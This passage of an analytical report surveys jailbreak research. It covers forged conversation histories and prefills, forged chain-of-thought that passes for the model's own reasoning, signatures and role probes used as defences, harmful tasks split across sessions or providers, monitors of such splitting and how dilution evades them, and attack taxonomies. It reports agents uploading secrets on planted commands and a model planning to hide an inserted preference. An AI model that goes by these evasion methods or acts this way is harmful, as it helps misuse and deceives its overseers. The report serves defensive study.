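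By contrast, forged help cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 47 to 35, a bigger drop than forged refusals caused. The model may have treated a history full of security help as a warning sign. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the study's third condition, in which a task arrives in steps and the added context may help some models detect the overall purpose of the requests. They did not test this explanation on Sonnet's result. Wei and colleagues saw a comparable reversal in 2024, when adding harmful sample answers to the forged history cut the attack's success on the smaller Vicuna model from 66% to 37%. They suspected that the samples had made the model more cautious.

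A forged precedent can work even when it concerns a different subject. In a test of eight models on 20 ambiguous requests, the models complied in 67 of 160 cases after forged refusals and in 123 after forged help on the same topic. After forged help with an unrelated password reset, they complied in 108. Most of the difference between 67 and 123 therefore came from whether the history contained help or refusals, and the rest came from the topic.

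These effects are much smaller than Microsoft's results would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues wrote their histories in advance and did not adapt them to get past a refusal, while Russinovich and Salem tailored the forged reply to the material they wanted and allowed five attempts. The 2026 figures measure how much an ordinary precedent changes a model's behavior, and a determined attacker could probably achieve a larger effect.

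### History that the provider holds

A provider can check the conversation history more easily than a claimed profession or break-in, because it ran the model that generated any genuine earlier replies and needs nobody else's records. The most direct remedy is to store the conversation and accept only the new message from the user. Russinovich and Salem note that storing every user's history could be expensive.

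Anthropic offers this as an option called message threads, which was still in beta in late 2026. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Message threads could help an honest shop, which would no longer have to trust its customers' browsers, though the shop could get the same protection by keeping conversations on its own server. They do not stop an API customer from forging a history, because he can still send the whole conversation himself.

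### Signed turns

Signatures let the provider detect changes to a conversation that the customer stores. The provider uses a secret key *k* to compute a short code *t* = *S*ₖ(*h*) from the history *h*, and sends the code with each reply. When the history comes back, the provider computes the code again and compares the two. Changing one word of *h* changes the code, and nobody can work out the new one without *k*. The code has to cover everything up to that point, or a user could move a genuine "yes" from one conversation into another.

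Anthropic introduced a check of this kind with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The check applies to thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning that the customer's software sends back with the rest of the conversation. A signature ties each block to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. If any of these has changed, the API rejects the request, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

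By late 2026 the check covered all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covered only accounts created since 31 August.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check is mainly meant to prevent distillation, not jailbreaks. In distillation, someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption was meant to hide. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic adds that the check stops people from replaying reasoning under different, possibly adversarial instructions.

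The check therefore protects the model's reasoning better than its replies. A history containing only ordinary text has no thinking blocks, so there is no signature to verify, and Anthropic still lets customers write earlier assistant messages of this kind, according to its documentation. The check does not cover a forged agreement in plain text, as in the Context Compliance Attack.

Signatures also can't protect a model that people run on their own machines. Russinovich and Salem propose changing such models to reject any history without a valid signature. But the model must also sign its new replies, so whoever runs it could get the signing key and sign a forged history.

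### Refusing messages that the customer wrote

A provider can also refuse assistant messages that its model did not write. Anthropic refuses prefills on every Claude model after the 4.5 generation, returning an error if the request ends with an assistant message. TrendAI reports that OpenAI's API and Amazon's Bedrock service also block prefills. Its source for OpenAI is a forum post by an OpenAI engineer, who regretted the loss of a useful feature but wrote that prefills got around some of the safety training. TrendAI also reports that Google's Vertex AI accepts prefills for some models, and it says it used a proxy to get them through to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure. Common programs for running open models accept prefills by default.

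All of these blocks concern the opening of the current reply. They don't prevent anyone from inventing an earlier one.

### What honest customers lose

Developers used prefills for ordinary purposes. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended them for skipping introductions, fixing the format of an answer and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The company now recommends other methods, including a feature that makes the reply follow a set format, but warns that an instruction in the system prompt does not guarantee how a reply begins. The replacements can also use more output tokens. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question takes one output token with a prefill on Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 without one on Opus 5.5, because the newer model thinks before it gives its one-letter answer.

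A ban on editing the history affects more people. Programs often summarise old turns when a conversation gets too long, insert a reminder and delete it afterwards, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic has built replacements for each, several still in beta. Customers who can't switch yet may have the thinking blocks removed, but the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

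Refusing every customer-written assistant message would be even more disruptive. Developers write sample exchanges to show a model what they want, and a customer who changes providers brings a history that the new provider never signed. The provider could accept such turns but label them as the customer's text, which would keep the examples without attributing them to the model. The comparison with open role-play suggests that the label would weaken many forgeries, though InternLM's result shows that it would not do so for every model.

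## Text that passes for the model's own reasoning

Yong and Bach found that reasoning models sometimes generate an excuse for helping with a harmful request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an attacker can supply the excuse by adding text that reads like the model's own reasoning, which the model then treats as a conclusion it has already reached. They call this attack CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. It depends on the model failing to distinguish its own reasoning from text it was given.

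### Tags and style

Reasoning models have a role tag for their reasoning, separate from those for the system, the user, tools and the model's answers. Each tag should indicate how much authority a text has. A user's text is a request, a tool's text is information, and the model's own reasoning is something to act on. If the model had to re-examine every earlier step before taking the next one, reasoning would be of little use.

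A user normally cannot add a real reasoning tag, because the provider's software turns anything he types into ordinary characters. He can still copy the style of the model's reasoning, and training gives a model little reason to rely on the tag instead. Nearly everything under the reasoning tag in its training data also sounds like reasoning, so a model that went by style would get almost every example right, and would go wrong only when the text did not match its tag. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about telling users from tools.

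Ye and colleagues call the resulting error role confusion, in which a model attributes text to the wrong role and gives it that role's authority. Anthropic's signatures on its models' reasoning, described in the previous section, do not prevent this error because the forged reasoning arrives in an ordinary user message.

### Results on harmful requests

Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, which Yong and Bach also used. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote forged reasoning for each request, and the target model received the request and the forgery in one message. Ye's team later tested three models from other companies.

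| Models | Request alone | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | Over 80% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| GLM-4.6 | not reported | 92% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | not reported | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2 | not reported | 74% |

Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* reported a rise from near zero to roughly 60% "across every model tested". The 60% is an average over the six OpenAI models, and all three GPT-5 models fell below it.

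Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Ye and colleagues report similar success rates when they used a comparable model instead. The judge decided whether an answer provided the information requested, not whether the information was correct, so the rates may overstate the practical harm. The comparison with the bare requests is fair because they ran under the same settings. However, the paper took its near-zero rates for standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's model cards.

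Ye and colleagues chose OpenAI models partly because they reason about safety rules before answering. This choice may have favoured the attack, since a forged conclusion about those rules could take effect during that reasoning. The results for GLM, Kimi and MiniMax show that other companies' models had the weakness too.

### Why an absurd reason works

Some of the forged reasoning was deliberately absurd. In one example, the reason given for explaining how to make cocaine was that the user was wearing a green shirt. Other forgeries relied on a lucky coin, a dog or the time of day. Absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

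In a second control, Gemini rewrote the forgeries in ordinary language but kept the same justification for helping. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, so the ridiculous arguments had worked mainly because of their style.

This is hard to explain as persuasion, because a model weighing the argument should have responded more to its quality than its phrasing. The models presumably had enough general knowledge to recognize that a shirt has no bearing on drug policy, but they seem not to have applied it to text they took for their own conclusion. In an online write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues add that the attack, unlike most jailbreaks, does not weaken as requests become more extreme.

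However, the rewriting may have changed more than the apparent author. A plain statement that the rules allow something may be easier to recognise as a user's attempt to get round them. To test their explanation more directly, Ye and colleagues looked inside the models.

### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Ye and colleagues trained a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates from these numbers which tag a token is under. They trained it on identical passages of neutral web text placed under each of the five tags, so that only the tag differed. If they had used ordinary conversations, the probe could have learned to recognise questions instead of the user's tag.

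For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, they define

CoTness(*t*) = *P*(reasoning | *h*ₜ),

the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning tag. Userness and Toolness are the same measure for the user's tag and the tool tag.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the model's answers 5%. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user's tag, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. The probe had learned only from the effect of tags, yet it responded to style. The researchers infer that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

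The finding also holds for users and tools. Across 200 conversations and four open models, text from real users still had an average Userness of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, when the researchers put it under a tool tag. Its Toolness never exceeded 20%.

The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the plain rewrites. The score also predicted which attacks would succeed before the model had written anything. When Ye and colleagues pooled the 313 forgeries with their 313 rewrites and grouped them by score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

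Part of that rise comes from pooling the original forgeries with the rewrites. The originals scored high and usually worked, while the rewrites scored low and usually failed, so success would rise with the score even if the score did not predict success among forgeries in the same style. A test with agents avoids some of this problem. Ye and colleagues hid one command in web pages with 212 different framings, many of which stated who was supposed to be speaking. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest, and Userness still predicted success among framings that all attributed the command to the user.

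An accurate predictor may not measure the cause of what it predicts. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a small Qwen model was reading a command as an instruction or as data. The probes scored 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when formatting cues pointed the wrong way. The researchers then altered the model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data. This never changed which tool the model chose when they did it in layers 8 to 16, but it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. The distinction was therefore readable well before the layers where changing it had much effect.

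The rewriting experiment is better evidence that style causes the failure, because it tested how changing the text affected the model's behavior. The probe evidence is also weaker for reasoning than for users. According to the write-up, every model tested separated users from assistants cleanly, but fewer separated reasoning from the rest, and gpt-oss-20b did so unusually well.

### The border with prompt injection

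Forged reasoning in a chat is not prompt injection by the first section's test, because the user is entitled to make requests. Most of the StrongReject requests also fail the test for a condition-based jailbreak, because a model should refuse them anyway. The false condition is the source of the text, which the user wrote but which passes for the model's own reasoning. The user's right to make a request does not include deciding for the model whether to grant it. Ye and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role.

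An attacker can also exploit this confusion against an innocent user by hiding commands in a web page that the user's agent reads. In another experiment, a user asked an agent with access to a file of secrets to summarise a Wikipedia page. The page contained a hidden command to upload the file. Without forged reasoning, the command worked on 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked on 26%. With forged reasoning, it worked on 56% to 70%, counting any attempt to upload the file. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed before it went ahead.

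Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues point to reports that Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this could approve its own actions when it should have waited for a person to approve them.

### Whether newer models resist

The success rates for forged reasoning come from models that were current in late 2025. The leading closed models now mostly resist the attack, according to the write-up, which was last updated in June 2026 and gives no figures. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to discount reasoning that differs in style from their own, rather than to identify its source. They worry that a model that discounts reasoning-like text may also discount its real reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does next.

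Newer models still mistake text from tools for text from users. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published tests in which text returned by a tool imitated both the wording and the layout of a user's message. They sent models harmful tasks from AgentDojo this way and also as real user messages, to account for tasks that a model would refuse from anyone.

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when a tool result imitated the user |
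|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5 refused most of the tasks, but it carried out the planted ones about as often as those from the user. The test let the attacker insert any characters, including ones a careful product could filter out. It did not include forged reasoning, so the claim that closed models now resist that attack may still be right.

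Defences that recognise known forgeries can fail when an attacker rewords the forgery. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested forged reasoning on agents with and without a defence called SENTINEL, which cut the original attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. Reworded forgeries succeeded on GPT-4o at least 98% of the time in both cases. The paper's own method, which checks what happened instead of relying on the model's judgement, stopped both kinds of forgery, though these figures come from the method's developers. Such a check can expose a false claim that an agent has already completed a step. It seems less useful against a forged opinion that a request is acceptable, since no event would confirm or refute that opinion.

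### Whether stronger marking would be enough

Adding more tags of the same kind may do little. Ye and colleagues found that later passages in long system prompts registered less and less as system text, and that inserting more system tags made no difference.

Genuine role markers still influence models more than the style account suggests. A role marker is normally a reserved token that appears at real boundaries between messages, but the software that prepares the model's input may instead encode the same characters as several ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, planted forged markers in tool results and changed only this encoding. Using ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open model families.

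Both versions contained identical characters, so style cannot explain the difference. On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, apparently because it could still recognise the forged turn by reasoning about the text. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. The claim that text that sounds like a role is indistinguishable from text that actually has that role is therefore too strong, at least for these models.

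People who run open models can use this result as a defence, but the standard setting has gaps. Zhan and colleagues examined 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting left the markers around tool results unprotected. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) found that removing the reserved marker stopped forged turns in cases where a warning in the system prompt did not. Neither measure directly addresses forged reasoning, which works without any marker.

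Training a model to ignore misleading style may not protect it against misleading layout. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify who had sent a message, training it against each kind of deception separately. The model did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training on fake layout gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content helped only slightly against a few of the fake layouts.

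A provider could instead look for role confusion as it happens, since its software can always identify the true source of each message. Edelman and colleagues improved the role probes by training them on whole conversations of random tokens, and the new probes almost perfectly separated clean tool results from those that imitated a user. Probes closer to the original design did less well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to detect prompt injection on Qwen and Gemma models, and they scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. In principle, a probe could flag a user message that registers as reasoning, but Edelman and colleagues tested only imitations of the user.

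Such a check would not help if the false text were already in the model's reasoning, because the tag would then be correct. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two cases in which researchers inserted a hateful preference into the reasoning. The model treated the preference as its own decision and planned to hide it from the user.

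## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

Besides adding false text, as in forged reasoning, a user can mislead a model by leaving out the rest of a task so that each request seems complete. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this a decomposition attack in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The requests achieve a harmful goal together, but none does so alone.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, taking photos for online listings, and resale websites. Many honest people ask each of these questions, but someone who asks all four may be planning to sell fake concert tickets.

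### What the combination reveals

Suppose one user in 10,000 is a forger who asks all four questions, and an honest user has a 1% chance of asking each one, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, each of these questions a user asks multiplies the odds that he is a forger by 100. About 99% of users who have asked one question are honest, compared with about half of those who have asked two and about 1% of those who have asked three.

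If the harm from helping a forger is fifty times the benefit from helping an honest user, the first section's inequality requires 98% of the senders to be honest. A model should therefore answer if it sees one question and refuse if it sees two. But a model that judges each question alone uses the 99% figure every time, so it answers all four.

In practice the evidence would be weaker, because honest people also tend to ask related questions together. A concert promoter could have good reasons to ask all four, and a monitor that treated the questions as independent would wrongly flag him.

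How much of the series anyone can see depends on where the user sends the requests. If he sends them all in one conversation, the model can read them together. If he starts a new conversation for each, the model sees only one at a time, though the company running it can still link them through his account. If he divides them among models from different companies, no single company has the full series.

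### Parts within one conversation

In August 2024, researchers led by the data company Scale AI showed that defences that looked strong against single messages could fail over a longer conversation (Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). They gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt on 240 harmful requests. The testers targeted four defences, all built on the small Llama 3 8B model. One of them, CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Against the other three, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

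The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts. About 92% of the successes on the 240 requests took more than one turn. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns, because the researchers also replaced automated attackers with people, and Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Some of the testers' tactics, such as disguising words with look-alike characters, didn't involve splitting a task. Others relied on gradual escalation, in which the tester hides the aim and steers the model towards it turn by turn.

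Escalation has since become less effective against some models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Crescendo, an automated form of escalation, on 50 dangerous biology questions. Crescendo obtained correct answers to 65.3% of the questions from GPT-4o, but only 13.0% from GPT-5. GPT-4o answered 42.0% correctly even when asked directly.

A conversation that builds up in steps can even make models more cautious. In the third condition of their cybersecurity study, Yang and colleagues took 75 requests, 25 from each risk class, and placed each in a prewritten dialogue. The dialogue moved from an explanation to a feasibility assessment and then a limited proof of concept, after which the user asked for another version. In one variant the user said that someone had reviewed the first version, and in the other that it did not work. This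 is how many of the 200 answers in each class complied, across eight models:

| Risk class | Direct request | After dialogue, version reviewed | After dialogue, version failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 199 | 180 | 186 |
| Ambiguous | 144 | 99 | 106 |
| High-risk | 102 | 64 | 70 |
| All (of 600) | 445 (74.2%) | 343 (57.2%) | 362 (60.3%) |

The models may have recognised where the dialogue was heading. In the first variant, 57 of the 105 answers that changed from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. But the models also complied less often with benign requests, so recognising harm cannot fully explain the change. The dialogue also included the original request word for word, whereas a real attacker would hide it.

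Two models became more compliant. In the first variant, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 59 of 75 requests, up from 44, and GPT-5.6 Terra with 46, up from 39. OpenAI's systems had blocked 19 direct requests to Sol and 10 to Terra before the model answered, but blocked none after the dialogue. The dialogue therefore seems to have got some requests past OpenAI's filter, although it made several other models more likely to refuse.

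### Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds

A separate monitor can follow a conversation and flag it when the requests together appear to form a harmful task. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on simulated conversations in which an agent used tools to carry out split tasks. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. The simpler monitor may have done so well because it read what the agent was about to do instead of the user's innocent-looking request.

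The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the goal. The whole-conversation monitor's alarms were well timed in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. The best monitor reached 49.5%, using two model calls per agent message instead of one. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

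Monitors also raised false alarms. With a few exceptions, those that focused on the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, depending on which model did the monitoring. In these tests, one model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated every tool, so results on real conversations could differ.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can block a conversation, ask about the user's intent, limit the detail of an answer or steer the conversation elsewhere. In a five-turn example, the monitor intervened on the two turns that involved covert surveillance and let the other three pass.

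### Parts in separate conversations

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by starting a new conversation for each part of a task, using the same subtasks on nine models. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained every subtask, 26% when the subtasks were sent in successive turns, and 37.4% when each was sent in a fresh conversation. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the conversations were separate, as one would expect if separating them hid the overall purpose from the models.

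The study covered only two goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, and counted a run as successful if the combined output met half of the scoring criteria. Splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successive turns helped the attacker in this study, unlike in the one by Yang and colleagues, perhaps because the whole task never appeared in these conversations.

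Brown and colleagues studied an attacker who has access to both a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them. The weak model cannot answer the biology questions itself, but it can break them into parts and combine the strong model's replies. The best version of this attack scored 50.6% with GPT-5, which scored 1.3% when asked directly. The multiple-choice format favours splitting because a weak model that always picks an option gets some questions right by luck, while a refusal scores nothing. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model did not refuse, so the attack's benefit came from avoiding refusals.

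A cautious answer can still help an attacker who needs only part of it. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the split questions and partly refused another 19.2%. Even so, when a panel of language models judged how useful each model's combined answers were for the harmful goal, GPT-5.2's compared well with the others.

Liao and colleagues also argue that better models increase the danger. Let *R*ₙ be the probability that the combined answers from a model *n* are harmful, and *R*\* the same probability for answers drawn from the distribution that the model's training approximates. For *k* requests, they prove that

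|*R*ₙ − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ measures how far the model's answers are from that distribution. As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R*ₙ has to move closer to *R*\*. This need not mean an increase, since *R*ₙ could start above *R*\*. The bound is also loose. With five requests it says nothing once Δ reaches 0.4, and Δ covers an entire answer, so small differences at each word add up. Their experiments are better evidence, because larger Qwen and Gemma models often gave answers that were more useful for the harmful goal than those of smaller models in the same family.

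### Monitors that remember a user

A company can link a user's conversations, but giving a monitor the full record does not always help. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a monitor that read the full log caught 13 of 26 attacks, while one that judged each session separately caught 14. A third monitor read a selection of up to 50 unusual items and caught 19. With so few attacks, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that harmless material makes attacks harder for a monitor to detect.

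Brown and colleagues' monitor likewise stores only a selection of each user's prompts, up to 30 that a classifier has scored as most harmful. A second model judges them together, which requires one extra model call for each new query. They measured performance by the probability that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 without the stored prompts and 0.86 with them. An off-the-shelf safety classifier that judged the split requests one at a time scored 0.60.

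Magnet keeps a checklist instead of a selection of messages. Experts first list the components that an attacker needs for each harmful goal. A model then reads the assistant's replies in each session *j* and produces a row of zeros and ones, *v*ⱼ, with a one for every component the replies supplied. The user's record is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₘ,

where *m* is the number of sessions. The monitor flags the user when *V* contains a set share of the components for any goal. Repeating a session or adding a harmless one does not change the record.

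Liao and colleagues use a small model with 22 million parameters to search for past queries that seem to serve the same goal as the new one, even on different topics. Another model then judges the group. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, retrieving five past queries instead of one raised the detection rate from 52.1% to 74.1%.

| Monitor | What it judges | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
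| Isak and Dressman, single sessions | Each session alone | 44.6% | 3.8% of alarms |
| Isak and Dressman, selected messages | The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 5.5% of alarms |
| Isak and Dressman, Magnet | The checklist | 75.0% | About 4.5% of alarms |
| Liao and colleagues | The new query and five past ones | 74.1% | 8.7% of alarms |
| *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* | Up to 50 selected items | 73.1% | None of the ordinary harmless cases, 21.4% of the hard ones |

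The tests used different attacks, so only the rows from Isak and Dressman's study can be compared with each other. In that study, Magnet's lead over the 20-message monitor is only about five attacks.

A larger share of Magnet's alarms would be false in ordinary use than in Isak and Dressman's test. About half of the 336 test cases were attacks, and Magnet wrongly flagged roughly 3.6% of the harmless ones. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, the same rates would produce about 36 false alarms and catch 0.75 attackers per 1,000 users on average, so only about 1 alarm in 50 would be correct. A company could use such a monitor to choose accounts for human review, but banning everyone it flagged would be unfair to many honest users.

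### Hiding the parts among unrelated requests

An attacker can dilute the harmful series with harmless requests. Brown and colleagues found that this defeats a monitor that reads only a user's most recent queries, because the harmless requests push the harmful series out of the set it reads. Storing the most suspicious prompts instead worked better, but heavy dilution still considerably increased false alarms for every classifier they tried.

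Isak and Dressman report that adding harmless sessions made little difference to their monitors. They also tried flooding the record with copies of one attack session to crowd out the other stages. The 20-message monitor's detection rate rose from 59% to 71% with 15 copies, then fell to 43% with 25. Magnet's rate stayed between 62% and 73%.

Similar-looking queries hide the parts of a split task better than a large number of random ones. Liao and colleagues hid the parts of split tasks among 50,000 real user queries, and their search still ranked another part of the same task first 95.7% of the time. When they added five similar-looking queries from other tasks for each search, the rate fell to 77.2%. When they added further competing tasks, the five search models they compared succeeded on only 51% to 62% of searches that started from part of a harmful task.

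Magnet resists dilution because its record only grows, but this also means an honest user may gradually fill it. For example, a security trainer might build a sample login page one month and write a mock phishing email the next, both for staff exercises. The checklist also misses any attack whose components the experts have not listed.

### Privacy and shared accounts

Liao and colleagues point out that their monitor would require companies to keep and search sensitive conversations, which raises problems of consent, retention and access. Strict deletion rules protect honest users but limit how much history a monitor can search. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, an attacker can wait 31 days between parts of the task. A checklist would let the company delete the text sooner, but a note that someone has obtained three of the five components of a weapon is also sensitive, and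 the user would find it hard to dispute once the conversations were gone.

All these monitors treat each account as one person. A hundred employees who share an account may therefore look like one person with a suspicious range of interests, while an attacker can split requests across several accounts so that each record is incomplete. High volume can expose an attacker, as the sustained activity of GTG-1002 eventually did, but a patient attacker may need only a few requests. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. These are harder to change, but families, offices and universities often share them, so linking accounts this way would again combine the records of different people.

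### Parts spread over several companies' models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can misuse a combination of models without bypassing any safeguards. They tried to get models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused, and Meta's Llama 2 70B complied but usually wasn't capable enough. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, 43% of 300 tasks succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. Neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3%. This was the largest gain among the pairs they tested. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus.

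Opus gave a secure program to someone who asked for one, so this was not a jailbreak in the sense defined in the first section. But the user's plan for the program was a condition that mattered, because it would have been a reason to refuse. As with "fix this code", the wording of the request didn't reveal that condition.

Anthropic's records would have shown only an ordinary programming request. The attacker could have run Llama on his own machine, where no company would see the second step. If both models ran on company servers, the companies could compare records, but they would have to match accounts and share the conversations of many honest customers. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models together with other models and keep testing after release, since another company's new model may make an existing one more useful to an attacker.

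An attacker could also send each part to whichever model is least likely to recognise its purpose. Isak and Dressman did not test this, but they expect it to work better than their own attack, which used models from a single family in each run.

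## How catalogues classify and rate these attacks

Researchers have built catalogues of attacks so that companies comparing them mean the same thing by "false authority" or "forged history". They have also built severity scales to help companies decide which jailbreak reports to deal with first. Neither suits condition-based jailbreaks well, because a catalogue describes the attacker's text and a severity scale describes what the attacker gains, but neither shows whether a request's assumptions are true.

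### What the catalogues sort on

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, meaning how they get past a model's safeguards. Its taxonomy, used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), has four families, eight categories and 17 "leaves", the most specific mechanisms. Each attack goes under one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. The taxonomy keeps the mechanism separate from the harm, so role-play is the same category of attack whether the request concerns weapons or fraud.

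FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safety of AI models, takes attacks apart instead. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, work with 67 building blocks, which they sort by the job each one does:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request.
- 21 augmentations support the request without carrying it, for instance by giving the model a persona or appealing to a false authority.
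- 17 transformations change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Each block also acts on one or more layers of the model's input: the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, the tools, and any follow-up turns. An attack usually combines several blocks, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

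*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding, conflicting goals, and data poisoning, which here means planting false or harmful material in the conversation. The taxonomy draws on earlier lists and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva, a small Italian model. One conversation can have several labels.

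The fourth catalogue, PIAtlas, is about prompt injection, but many of its entries also describe jailbreaks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) start from a fixed request and list six other parts of the text that an attacker can change to make a model comply: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason for complying, the situation, and the form of the response. Each part is a class. The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and an attack gets every label that fits.

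Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if it overrides instructions from an application or a user. Their catalogue therefore doesn't strictly cover someone who pretends to be a nurse when writing to a model with no system prompt, though its categories still describe the tactic.

The best-known security standards are less help in classifying these attacks. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, has ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in every edition since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis say that OWASP's lists, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST each sort on a different basis. They share little beyond the distinction between direct injection, where the attacker is the user, and indirect injection, where the attacker plants text for the model to find.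 Falsely claiming to be a nurse, forging a conversation and splitting up a task are all direct attacks, so this distinction does not separate them.

### Where the six kinds of attack fall

The MLCommons entries in the table are the least certain because they are inferred from its category names and stated scope. "No example" means none of FAR.AI's published examples matches.

| Attack | MLCommons | FAR.AI | Giarrusso and colleagues | PIAtlas |
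|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated purpose | No place | No example | "No technique" | Plain command |
| False identity or authorisation | Probably content framing and deception | Augmentation: false authority | Persuasion, privilege escalation or benign context framing | Authority claim or pretext |
| Harm presented as already done | Probably content framing and deception | No example | Benign context framing or false facts | False premise, often with a persona |
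| Forged conversation history | Unclear if typed into a message, out of scope if sent through an API | Augmentation: fabricated turns | Prefix injection, many-shot jailbreaking or repeated request | Fabricated dialogue |
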